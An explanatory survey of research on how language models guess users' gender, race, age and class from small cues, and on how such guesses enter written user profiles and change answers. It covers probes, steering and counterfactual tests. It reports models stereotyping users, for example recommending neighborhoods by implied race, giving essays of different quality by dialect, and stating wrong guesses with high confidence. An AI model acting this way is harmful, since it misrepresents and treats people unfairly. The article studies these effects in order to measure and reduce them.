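# Stereotyped guesses in the user profiles that language models write from a few preferences

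## From a few choices to a description of a person

Personalization means fitting a language model's answers to the individual user. Many systems store information about the user as a short written description. A model writes the description from what the person has chosen or said, and later answers draw on it. These descriptions can contain guesses. A model that has seen somebody ask about knitting may write that the person is a woman, because knitting and women often appear together in text, and the guess then looks just like something the person said.

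### What the system has seen

*Preference evidence* is what a system has actually seen of a person: choices between answers, ratings, remarks, requests. Researchers often work with pairwise comparisons, where the person reads two answers to one question and picks the better. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, give the comparison a simple formal shape. Each user $u$ places some private value $R_u(q,\tau)$ on an answer $\tau$ to a question $q$. Nobody can observe $R_u$. The system observes only

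$$y = \text{sign}\big(R_u(q,\tau_1) - R_u(q,\tau_2)\big),$$

which is $+1$ when the user prefers the first answer and $-1$ when the user prefers the other one.

A person's choice of one answer over another doesn't show how much better the chosen answer was or why the person chose it. Ryan and colleagues call the missing reason the problem of *preference attribution*. The person may have picked the answer for its content or for its presentation, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

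Comparisons are also scarce. Ryan and colleagues put the usual number at 5 to 15 per user. They started from a dataset of 13,383 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and only 1,004 of those users had made at least five comparisons. Among the Chatbot Arena users who passed all their filters, the median was 7. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, the median was 22, but the median user had held only five conversations, so many of those 22 comparisons concern the same topic.

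A developer who wants a model of average taste can pool everyone's comparisons, so it doesn't matter if each person provides only a few. *PerSPL* (2026), a paper on reward models (models that score answers by how well people would like them), points out that a personalized model has to learn about each user from that user's own limited feedback. Some methods make up for this by also learning from other users. This is statistically sensible, but it is a mild form of guessing about one person from what is known about others, and the stronger forms cause the problems described below.

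### Why the evidence becomes a text

A *preference summary* is a short text that one model writes from evidence of a person's preferences. The answering model receives it with each new question. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for such summaries by describing the problems with three alternatives. Training a separate model for every user costs far too much, and a handful of comparisons isn't enough data to train one. Pasting the person's raw history in front of every question needs no training, but the history is long and noisy and takes up room that the task needs, and models tend to do worse as their input grows. A developer can also represent the person as a vector, a list of numbers that a model has learned to use, but people can't interpret the numbers and a different model can't use them without retraining.

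A short text profile avoids most of these problems. A model writes it once, and the system reuses it with little computation. The developer, or the person described, can read and correct it. It also works with any model that accepts text, including commercial models whose internals outsiders can't access.

There is a price, and it shows in the notation that Chen and colleagues use. An inference model turns the user's signals $c$ into a summary $z$, and a generation model then produces an answer $y$ to a question $x$:

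$$z \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid c), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z).$$

The formula for the answer does not include the signals $c$. The answering model gets the summary without the choices behind it, so it can't check a line of the summary against them. A developer can read and understand a line and still not know where it came from.

Commercial chatbots build up something similar one line at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT keeps a "memory" of its users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user can ask the system to remember something, or the system can save a detail unasked because it might be useful later. Each line is a *saved memory entry*, and it has the same role as one line of a preference summary. Entries can record much more than likes and dislikes, and one example in the paper describes a user's fear of failure, particularly over career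 decisions.

### Two summaries of Sam

An invented user, Sam, asked for help with a knitting pattern and chose the shorter of two answers. Sam then asked for a bread recipe and chose the version in metric units, and later asked for a weightlifting plan and chose the one without praise. The system has no other information about this user, and both men and women use the name Sam.

A plain summary of this evidence might read:

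> The user chose the shorter of two answers about a knitting pattern, the metric version of a bread recipe, and the weightlifting plan without praise. They probably like brief, plain answers and metric units.

A padded one might read:

> Sam is an older European woman who likes brief, plain answers and metric units.

The last sentence of the plain summary is an inference that goes beyond Sam's choices. It needs the "probably" because Sam may have rejected the longer knitting answer because it contained a mistake, not because it was longer. But the inference is about Sam, and anyone who doubts it can check the choice it came from.

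The padded summary is arguably better written, since it gives a picture of a person. Its extra words come from *cues*, which are details in the evidence that are statistically associated with some group, such as a name, a hobby, a dish or a spelling. Knitting suggests a woman, probably an older one. Metric units suggest Europe to someone writing for American readers, though they are just as standard in Australia, India and Japan. Weightlifting, if anything, suggests a younger man, and the padded summary leaves it out.

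*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) defines stereotypes as overgeneralizations about a person's characteristics based on their demographic group. A *stereotyped inference* is therefore a claim about a person that rests on what is typical of a group rather than on evidence about that person. The reasoning can go from a trait to a group (Sam knits, so Sam is an older woman) and then from the group to other traits (Sam is an older woman, so Sam is a beginner with weights). These later guesses are harder to catch because the group is no longer mentioned.

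*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) uses the wider term *over-inference* for any claim about a user that goes beyond what the available evidence supports. The term covers both stereotyped inference and invention. If the padded summary had added that Sam once broke a wrist, for example, the model would have made that up without relying on a stereotype.

The padded summary doesn't mark any difference between "likes metric units" and "European". Sun and colleagues propose labeling each line of a summary with its *evidence status*, which records whether the person stated the claim, the model inferred it from named evidence, or nothing supports it. Sam never said anything about units, so "likes metric units" counts as inferred, with the bread recipe as the named evidence. If Sam had typed "metric, please", the same line would count as stated. Only the cues suggest "older",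 "European" and "woman", and a label would show that.

### Unsupported is not the same as false

Sun and colleagues distinguish over-inference from factual hallucination, in which a model produces false statements about the world. "Only Europeans bake in grams" is a false statement of this kind, and a reference book can be used to correct it. "Sam is European" is a statement about a person, which can be checked only against what Sam has said and done. A fact-checker that catches every error about bread would therefore still accept the padded summary.

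The guess about Sam could also be right. A 68-year-old woman in Lyon and a 31-year-old man in Melbourne could both have made exactly these three choices. The model would have the same evidence for each and write the same padded summary. That summary would be true only of the woman, but the evidence would be too thin to support it in either case. Sun and colleagues therefore score a claim that goes beyond the revealed facts as over-inference even when the person's full profile agrees with it, because a working system has no access to that profile.

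Some inferences are properly supported. If the woman in Lyon had said that she retired last year after four decades of teaching in the same French town, a system could infer "older" from her remark and, with a little less certainty, "lives in France". It should include both lines in the profile and label them "inferred from named evidence".

Cues are evidence. If most knitters are women, learning that somebody knits raises the odds that this person is a woman. That supports a probability about Sam, but not a flat line that reads "woman", and a string of such lines is even less justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sam's choices made "older", "European" and "woman" each 70 percent likely, independently of one another. All three would be true only about 34 percent of the time, yet the padded summary states them without even a "probably". How often group-based guesses are right, and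 how useful they are when right, is an empirical question. The definitions here only settle what a line can be said to be based on.

### Guessing, acting on the guess, writing it down

"The model stereotyped Sam" can mean that the model made a guess about Sam, that the guess changed an answer, or that the summary stated the guess as a fact. In practice, these don't always happen together, so a test for one can miss the others.

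*Implicit personalization* is the process of inferring a user's background from cues and changing the answer to match, without being told the background or asked to use one. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user who asks what "color" a football is. The model first guesses from the American spelling that the user is American, then fits its answer to that guess by saying "brown". If the user had written "colour", the model would have described a black and white ball. It could also have avoided guessing by describing both balls.

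Whether that is bad depends on the case, and researchers disagree about it. Jin and colleagues consider the football answer helpful to the user, but think it unethical for a model to give educational help of different quality to users from different socioeconomic backgrounds. Neplenbroek and colleagues are more cautious. They think a model should ideally stay fairly neutral about who the user is when the user hasn't said, even if the conversation fits a stereotype. The two groups would probably agree about Sam. Giving grams as well as cups does no harm, but suggesting lighter weights because the model assumes Sam is an older woman could spoil the plan.

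A model can also encode a guess about a user without the guess affecting its answer. If Sam asks for 180 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit, the answer is the same whoever Sam is. To find such guesses, researchers use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that they train on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) to detect what those activations encode. If a probe outputs "woman" after the knitting question, that suggests the model encodes the guess, but it doesn't show whether the guess would change the weightlifting plan.

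Testing whether a cue changes a model's answers requires a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that are identical except for that cue, so that any systematic difference between the answers comes from it. Jin and colleagues saw no way to set a model's guess directly, so they rewrite the input, keeping its meaning and changing only the background that its style implies. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses whole dialogues, matched in topic, with and without cues such as foods and hobbies, and never names the group in them. In Sam's case, one could replace the knitting pattern with a woodworking pattern and leave everything else the same. One would then compare the weightlifting plans, because Sam's choice of craft should make no difference to them. The answers about the patterns would differ anyway, since yarn and timber call for different advice.

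A test's results also depend on which users it includes. The man in Melbourne is a *counter-stereotypical user*, someone, real or constructed, whose traits go against the usual group association. Sun and colleagues construct a set of such users, including a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. If every user in a test resembled the woman in Lyon, checking the guesses against the users' real traits would reveal very few errors.

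A guess that stays within one conversation can disappear when the conversation ends. Once it is written into a summary, it can affect an answer weeks later, perhaps from another model that never received the knitting question. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized models affect people over time, uses the term *second-order personalising* for when a model adjusts its behaviour to inferences it has drawn about the user. The researchers kept this out of their study by instructing the model to use the information it had received about each participant and not to speculate further. That instruction is reasonable, but it relies on the information being sound. If a model receives the padded summary with the same instruction, "older European woman" is part of the information it has received, so it can follow the instruction exactly and still treat Sam as an older European woman, which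 Sam may not be.

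## Testing whether a model guesses traits from small cues

Asking a model directly whether it has guessed Sam's gender works badly, so researchers have had to look for other methods. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried the direct question and three alternatives on the same conversations, so their study shows how to run such a test and how much the result depends on the method.

### Fourteen thousand scripted conversations

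In a real conversation, somebody who likes miso soup may also have mentioned growing up in Osaka, and a tester can't tell which detail produced the guess. Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided this by scripting the user's side. The user greets the model and then, for six rounds, puts one item into a stock sentence, such as being "really into" a hobby, and asks for advice. The model writes its own replies. Most of the 404 items come from social science articles that link them to a group, such as miso soup to Asian people, beer to men, and trips to the mall to teenagers. A few neutral items, such as bread and water, serve as a control.

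The study covers 13 groups across age, gender, race and socio-economic status. The greeting either states the user's group or leaves it out, which gives four types of conversation.

| Greeting | Items | Conversations | What the type tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group stated | Neutral | 250 | The default reading of a user |
| No group stated | Stereotypical | 3,000 | Whether cues alone produce a guess |
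| Group stated | Neutral | 3,250 | Whether the model retains what the user said |
| Group stated | Stereotypical of another group | 7,500 | What happens when the two conflict |

The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Researchers can download all three and read their activations, which the method requires. The models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and old by now.

### Four measures of a guess

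Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their linear probes on greetings alone. Some greetings stated a group and some stated nothing, and after each one the team inserted an unfinished sentence of the form "I think the race of this user is". If $h$ is the vector of activations at that point, a linear probe computes a score for every group $g$ and picks the highest:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\max_g \,(w_g \cdot h + b_g).$$

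The probe can output "no information". Its training data contained no hobbies or foods, so if it outputs "Asian" after six rounds of preferences such as miso soup, the model's activations have come to resemble those that follow "I'm an Asian person". Earlier probes did not keep such cues out of the training data, because researchers had trained them on conversations in which a model played the user and expressed the user's group largely through stereotypes.

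*Surprisal*, which needs no training, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word, so likely words have low surprisal. The team inserted the same unfinished sentence into each conversation and recorded which group's name had the lowest surprisal as its ending. This measure has no "no information" option, so some group always has the lowest surprisal. In Llama, "female" had the lowest surprisal in every neutral conversation and in 99.6 percent of those with stereotypically female items. Without the neutral conversations for comparison, 99.6 percent would look like a strong guess based on those items.

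The other two measures use the model's ordinary answers. The direct question is "What is my race?" or the equivalent for another attribute. The indirect questions, five per attribute, ask for something that should depend on the attribute, such as a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture. A program then searches for group names and counts an answer only if it names exactly one group. This keyword search misses a good deal, such as the "budget-friendly" options that Llama sometimes offered to users who had said their income was low.

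### What direct questions miss

After conversations full of stereotypical items, the models almost never named the stereotyped group when the user asked directly. Neplenbroek and colleagues report a maximum of 2 percent of answers, although their detailed results include a few values of 2.4 percent. Gemma never named the group. The other measures gave very different results, as the table shows for stereotypically Asian items. Each cell gives the percentage of conversations (or of answers, for the questions) in which the measure indicated "Asian", first with neutral items and then with stereotypical ones.

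| Model | Probe | Surprisal | Direct question | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.4 → 98.8 | 0.8 → 98.4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 → 24.6 | 0 → 0.8 | 0 → 0 | 2.1 → 25.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0 → 0 | 4.8 → 11.6 | 0 → 0 | 2.9 → 4.5 |

A negative result on one measure is weak evidence about the others. A tester who only asked directly would find no sign of guessing in any of the three models. Reading the indirect answers as well would still reveal none in Gemma, even though its activations changed most. Surprisal alone would reveal none in Llama, although a quarter of its indirect answers treated the user as Asian.

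A model should decline to name the race of a user who hasn't mentioned it, but that answer isn't evidence that cues have had no effect elsewhere.

A tester can also make it harder for the model to decline. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user who likes the gym and lifting heavy weights asks for the infobox of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. The researchers write the start of the model's answer, up to the gender field, which the model then has to fill in. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) use multiple-choice questions instead. They reword each question, rotate the order of the options and average the probabilities the model gives each option, because models tend to favor certain positions in a list.

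Like surprisal, forced answers don't show whether a model would otherwise have guessed a trait. The options for gender in Holmov and colleagues' questions are male, female and non-binary, with no "can't tell", so the model has to guess. The method is still worth running on a system that writes user profiles, because a profile template with a gender field also forces a guess.

Gemma's probe readings also need some caution. After six rounds of neutral items, the age probe output "child" in every conversation. The gender probe output "male" in 60.6 percent and "female" in 35.6 percent, with less than 4 percent for "non-binary" and "no information" together. Nothing in those conversations suggested a child or a man. A probe trained on one-line greetings may work poorly after six rounds of conversation. The jump from 7.4 to 98.8 is too large and too specific to dismiss for that reason, but a reading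 of around 60 percent "male" from this probe would mean very little on its own.

### When the user has already said who they are

In the largest group of conversations, the user's stated identity conflicts with the stereotype associated with the items. For example, a user says "I'm a woman" and then spends six rounds on stereotypically male interests.

In Llama, the probe output "male" for such users 38.6 percent of the time, against 0.4 percent when the items were neutral. It output the stated gender in only 55 percent of cases. When the same users asked Llama directly for their gender, it answered correctly 97.6 percent of the time. The stereotypes overrode the probe's reading, but Llama could still use what the user had said, so it would be inaccurate to report that "Llama forgot that the user was a woman".

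Gemma's answers showed more of the effect. In 7.8 to 26.3 percent of its answers to indirect questions, it named the stereotyped gender even though the user had stated a different one. The rate was highest for non-binary users who mentioned stereotypically female interests. Stereotyped items also affected Gemma's answers to direct questions, by making it omit the user's stated race, not guess a wrong one. It correctly named the race of Black users in 71.6 percent of direct answers when they talked about neutral items, but in 18 percent when they talked about stereotypically Hispanic items.

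The effect varied by model and attribute. Stereotypically white items barely changed Gemma's readings for users who had said they were Asian or Black. Llama's readings mostly matched the race users had stated, with white users the main exception. Gender was the only attribute for which stereotypes shifted all three models' readings away from what users had said.

### Steering the reading back

If a probe can find a direction in the activations that corresponds to "male", a developer can push the activations along it. Neplenbroek and colleagues did this by adding the probe's own weights to the activations in ten of the later layers while the model answered the test questions:

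$$h' = h + N\,w_g.$$

The factor $N$ sets the strength of the push. The team chose it based on output quality, using 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were about a hundred times smaller.

Steering towards the identity the user had stated worked well. For men with stereotypically female interests, the share of conversations in which "male" had the lowest surprisal for Gemma rose from 51.2 to 100 percent. This result is partly circular, because the team measured surprisal after the same unfinished sentence it had used to train the probe. The indirect answers are better evidence, and the share of them that named the stated gender rose from 46.4 to 81.4 percent. The paper reports that the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77 percent of conversations for all models, but its results for Gemma include a few lower values, down to 68.8 percent for Hispanic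 users with stereotypically Black interests.

The method can fail when $N$ is too large. In one case, a story about a man's hobby turned into an endless loop about a "son".

When the user had stated nothing, the team steered the models towards "no information", but this mostly failed. Llama named the stereotyped group more often after steering, with the share of indirect answers rising from 34.3 to 42 percent for Hispanic items and from 25.8 to 32.3 percent for Asian ones. Gemma's answers about gender improved by 5 to 7 points. One possible reason for the failure is that the probe learned "no information" from bare greetings such as "Hi". Steering in that direction may make the activations look like the start of a conversation without making the model more careful about a user's race.

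This way of fixing profiles didn't work for people who, like Sam, never stated a gender.

### Names, jobs and single edits

*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) repeated the basic probe experiment on somewhat larger models, up to the 24-billion-parameter Magistral, and compared the probes' readings with population statistics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained the probes on 2,500 prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class, each reduced to two options. The prompts also mentioned other people with different traits ("my neighbor is rich"), so that the probes would learn to detect the user's traits rather than anyone else's.

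The team then gave the models only a name or a job. For names, they report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen female name as more female than a randomly chosen male one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Magistral's probe reached 0.989 for gender from common first names and 0.984 for race from last names, with US census records as the standard. The team also ranked 50 occupations by the probe's gender reading and compared that with their ranking by the actual share of women in each job. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.785 and 0.866 in the three larger models. Class readings tracked hourly wages less closely, with correlations from 0.396 to 0.701.

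The associations probably come from the training text. OLMo's developers publish its training data. In a sample of that text, the share of women among people described as doing a job correlated at 0.795 with OLMo's gender reading for that job. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that this correlation does not demonstrate a cause.

A model whose guesses closely match the workforce can still be wrong about individual people. For example, it can correctly rank nursing above plumbing by share of women and still guess that every male nurse is a woman.

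An informal, unreviewed experiment tested much smaller cues in Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The experimenter took 48 everyday messages, changed one feature at a time to make 520 counterfactual pairs, and recorded how far each edit moved five probes. Adding emojis had the largest effect on the gender reading, with an average shift of 0.62 on the log-odds scale, against 0.035 for random edits. A neutral message already read as male with a probability of 0.94, and an average shift would lower that only to about 0.89. Even so, a single emoji flipped the gender reading in 15 percent of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Words about price, such as "cheapest" or "five-star", flipped the reading of socio-economic status in 27 percent of pairs. British spelling changed almost nothing, but none of the five probes covered nationality, the trait that spelling should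 reveal.

The main effects had the same direction in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but in two of them the standardized effect of emojis on gender was less than half as large. The strangest result is that the phrase "as a mum of three" lowered the reading from its default only to about even odds of male. It is hard to say what belief that reading would correspond to.

The choice of cue can also change what a test concludes about a model. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier dialogue and explicit labels, and finds that they lead to inconsistent conclusions. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), which Neplenbroek co-wrote, tests six types of cue. In her talk *How User Sociodemographics Inadvertently Affect LLM-User Conversations*, Neplenbroek reports that outputs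 from different cues often correlated across seven models, but varied enough that she warns against relying on any single cue. If swapping Sam's knitting for woodworking doesn't change the output, a tester should still try a name and a writing style before concluding that the model doesn't guess gender.

### From a readable direction to a belief

So far the probe readings have stood in for guesses. There are several reasons to doubt that they always are.

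The information may come from the text and not from anything the model worked out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with a *floor*, which is the score that a simple classifier gets from the input text alone, and a *ceiling*, which is the best score that the full input allows. What counts is how much of the gap the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

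A hypothetical probe that scores 0.96, where the floor is 0.95 and the ceiling is 1, has recovered only a fifth of the gap between floor and ceiling, even though its score looks excellent.

Garg applied this to well-known probes for users' age, gender, education and socio-economic status, which Yida Chen and colleagues published in 2024. The probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, and a classifier that only counted short sequences in the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these traits, so high scores on them don't show whether the model represents the user.

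This objection mostly doesn't apply to Neplenbroek and colleagues' main result. They trained their probe on greetings and then applied it to conversations about food and hobbies, where a word-counter that had learned "Latina" and "grandfather" would find neither word. But miso soup may activate something like "Asian" in a model because the topic is associated with Asia, without the model attributing anything to the user. None of the four conversation types tests for this by describing someone other than the user eating the soup. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's test with neighbors partly addresses the problem by showing that a probe can separate the user's traits from other people's when the prompt states them, but the question remains open for hobbies and foods.

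Probes trained on artificial cues may also fail on ordinary conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained probes like Neplenbroek's on prompts with explicit cues. They scored them with macro-F1, which penalizes misses and false alarms and weights rare and common groups equally. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 when used to predict the models' multiple-choice answers about users in a more natural set of conversations. Probes trained on those conversations scored about 0.7.

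That is a serious reason for caution about using a probe outside the setting it was built in. But it doesn't show which measure is right, because the standard here is the model's own forced answers, which have the weakness described above. Also, more than half of the roughly 58,000 "natural" texts were adversarial prompts, not ordinary chats.

Garg also points out that a model may not use information that can be correctly read from its activations, so testing for use requires an intervention. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti pushed models' activations along the race direction and asked the models to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. The answers moved steadily from one country to the other as the push increased. So that direction can influence an answer, but the much weaker push from a surname or a favorite sport may not have the same effect in normal use.

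Steering one trait can also change a model's answers about others. With Holmov and colleagues' best method, steering one trait in Llama changed 78 percent of the model's multiple-choice answers about that trait and 37 percent of its answers about the other twelve. A random push changed 13 percent of the targeted answers. If steering "gender" changes the model's advice, it may therefore have changed the model's guesses about income or education as well.

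A more convincing test would leave the cue in place, remove the probe's reading and see whether the stereotyped answers stop. Neplenbroek and colleagues came close to this by steering towards "no information", but Llama still gave stereotyped answers. The intervention may have been too crude, or the answers may depend on something that the probe doesn't read. In the second case, a developer could suppress the probe's reading completely and users would still get the same stereotyped answers.

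### How often the guesses are right

Before most of this work, privacy researchers had measured how well models guess personal traits from text. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich collected 520 real Reddit profiles and had people label them by hand for eight attributes, as *SPARC* (2026) recounts. GPT-4's first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.8 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 can infer your income, location or gender from chats*. That result shows what a model can infer from posts by people who reveal a lot about themselves. Many of the correct guesses were presumably supported inferences, based on evidence such as a mention of a local tram line.

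*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that a model's guesses about users' political alignment became substantially more accurate when the researchers combined its guesses over many posts by the same user and gave more weight to the confident ones. A system that builds a profile from a few choices has much less evidence to combine.

Users who don't fit stereotypes are a harder test, and the newest evidence on them is striking but comes from a very small study. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness. One was by a boy of 17, who wrote formally and cautiously, one by a woman of 28, and one by a man of 45, who joked about hockey tickets. The models had to match each answer to an age and gender, and random guessing would get a third right on average. In a separate condition,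 the models estimated the ages without any options, and Lee counted an estimate for the teenager as correct if it was within three years of his age or was a range that included 17.

| Model | Correct matches | Mean stated confidence | Teenager's age, no options given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
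| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

Newer models can do better than the stereotype when they have a short list to choose from. Without the list, even the best model got the teenager's age right only a third of the time, and a system that writes a profile normally has no list. In five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. The study of political alignment found the opposite. Adding a sentence to remind the models that writers adapt their style to their readers raised one model's accuracy by 21 points but had no detectable effect on the three weakest.

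Lee doesn't claim an error rate, which three texts on one topic couldn't establish. But the study covers recent commercial models, which the probe experiments don't. Outsiders can't read the activations of Claude, Gemini or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they have to test those models through their answers. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' comparison, only the indirect questions regularly produced answers that revealed a guess.

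## Testing whether the guess changes the answer

A model that has guessed Sam is an older woman may still write the weightlifting plan it would write for anyone. A tester has to compare answers to find out.

### Comparing answers to one request

A counterfactual-pair test has five steps:

1. Fix the request. Sam asks for a beginner's weightlifting plan in the same words every time.
2. Vary one cue. In half of the runs the earlier conversation is about a knitting pattern, and in the other half it is about a woodworking pattern.
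3. Sample repeatedly. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the tester collects many plans for each version.
4. Compare the gap between the versions with the variation among repeats of the same version.
5. Check whether the change follows the stereotype.

In an invented example, the tester collects 20 plans per version and records the starting squat weight in each. The weights average 24 kg after knitting and 32 kg after woodworking, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8 kg within each version. If the craft had no effect, a gap of 8 kg or more would still appear nearly half the time with one plan per version, but less than once in 100 tests with 20 plans per version.

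If the model suggests lighter weights when the user mentions knitting, the change fits the stereotype of an older woman. Heavier weights would show that the cue matters but not that the model is stereotyping. If the model adds stretches for hands tired from knitting, it is responding to knitting itself. To check whether a guess about the user explains the lighter weights, the tester can repeat the test with a different cue, such as signing the request "Samantha" or "Samuel". If "Samantha" gets lighter weights than "Samuel", a guess about gender becomes the more likely explanation.

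When the answers are free text, the tester needs some measure of distance between two texts. Let $\bar d_{AB}$ be the average distance between an answer to version A and an answer to version B, and let $\bar d_{AA}$ and $\bar d_{BB}$ be the average distances between repeats of the same version. The effect of the cue is then

$$E = \bar d_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar d_{AA} + \bar d_{BB}\right),$$

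which is close to zero if the cue does nothing. A distance has no direction, so the last step needs its own measure. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* handles this well for movie recommendations. One score compares the plot summaries of the recommended movies, and another counts how many of the five movies are associated with the cued group, minus the same count for a neutral conversation.

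A tester who tries enough cues will eventually find one that seems to change the answer. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) guards against this in a study of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 voices that differed in age, place, education and class, with instructions to keep every fact. The researchers explored 2,000 complaints freely, then fixed their analysis and ran it only once on 1,000 new ones.

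### The causal question behind the test

This kind of test has its formal basis in the framework that Jin and colleagues published in 2024. In their causal graph, a model takes two things from the input text $x$: the meaning $s$ of the request and possibly a guess $b$ about the user's background. Both can influence the answer $y$. Implicit personalization exists if there are two backgrounds $b_0$ and $b_1$ for which

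$$P\big(Y \mid do(B=b_0)\big) \neq P\big(Y \mid do(B=b_1)\big).$$

The notation $do(B=b_0)$ means that someone sets the guess to $b_0$ rather than observing it. The formula compares whole distributions of answers because an answer is text, not a single number.

Jin and colleagues approximate this by rewriting each request in the style of someone from another background, which they call *indirect intervention*. They collect answers to both versions of many requests. Because $s$ is the same in both versions, they treat $b$ as the cause of any systematic difference between the answers.

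For numerical answers, they use a permutation test. If the background has no effect, each difference within a pair was equally likely to have the opposite sign. A program therefore flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. For free text, they score the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1 and test whether the median falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

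They applied the method to three cases. In the first, seven models answered 1,650 questions that contained either American or British spellings and words. The similarity between paired answers was 0.83 to 0.85, and the test was significant for every model. Those numbers are hard to interpret because the test compares them with a preset threshold, not with the similarity between repeated answers to an identically worded question. If that similarity were also 0.85, the spellings and words would have changed nothing. The paper describes GPT-4 as showing the strongest effect, but GPT-4's answers were among the most similar.

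In the second case, the models wrote essays from 518 prompts in Standard American English, African American English or the English of second-language learners, and an automated scorer graded them. The paper concludes that only Alpaca, an early open model, gave the groups essays of different quality, but the results are less reassuring than that. Under the paper's stated rule, which treats p-values below 0.017 as significant, five of the other six models also gave the groups essays of different quality, including GPT-4. Their significant differences were much smaller, at 0.18 to 0.32 points compared with as much as 1.11 for Alpaca, and didn't all favor the same style of English.

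In the third case, the user stated a belief that was either true or false and then asked a question about something else. When the belief was false, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 7 points and Llama 2 70B's fell by more than 9.

Indirect intervention assumes that style affects the answer only through a guess about the user. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* reports a possible counterexample. When the researchers asked OLMo 2 7B to classify users as Black, White or unknown, it never answered "Black" for requests in African American English. Yet its advice differed by dialect more than that of any other model in the study. The reading level of the text also predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. The classification question may have missed a guess, as direct questions often do, but wording could also change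 an answer without any guess about the user. A counterfactual pair therefore shows that a cue changed the answer, but a tester needs further evidence, such as internal readings from probes, to show that a guess was responsible.

### Neighborhoods and universities

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots recommend different places to people of different races. They sent about 120,000 synthetic requests to seven commercial and open models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Half the requests were for five universities, and half were for five neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Grades, test scores, budgets and other preferences varied independently of race.

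Some users stated their race ("Keep in mind that I am Black"). Others implied it through dialect ("I be in school") or through associated items such as a sport, club, job or hobby. Kantharuban and colleagues found these items by asking each model what it stereotypically associated with each group, then removing items that appeared on several lists. This makes the cues stronger than those in a typical request, so the results show how a clear stereotype can affect the answer.

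The main measure is the average share of the user's own racial group $g$ in the recommended places $R$, according to US government data:

$$\text{Mean share}(R,g) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\frac{\text{number of } g \text{ people in } r}{\text{number of people in } r}.$$

The table gives the average percentage of Black residents in the neighborhoods that the models recommended to Black users. It leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the paper's neighborhood figures for that model partly duplicate its university figures.

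| Model | Nothing revealed | Dialect | Associated items | Race stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 13.1 | 13.2 | 18.7 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 12.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.4 | 9.4 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2 | 8.9 | 19.6 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9 | 10.4 | 20.6 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 |

Dialect had little effect. Associated items raised the Black share by 5.6 to 19.5 percentage points, although the user had said nothing about race. The effect on universities was smaller, with such items raising the Black share from 9.4 to 14.0 percent in GPT-4o and not at all in GPT-4o Mini. Asian and Hispanic users also generally received places with more people of their own group once they implied or stated their race. White users received much the same lists whatever they revealed.

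The models' reasons for their recommendations also varied, even when the requests differed only in dialect. The explanations emphasized lenient admissions for Hispanic users and chances to work part-time for Black users. All groups had the same transport needs, but the explanations mentioned subways and buses to Black users and access by car to Asian users.

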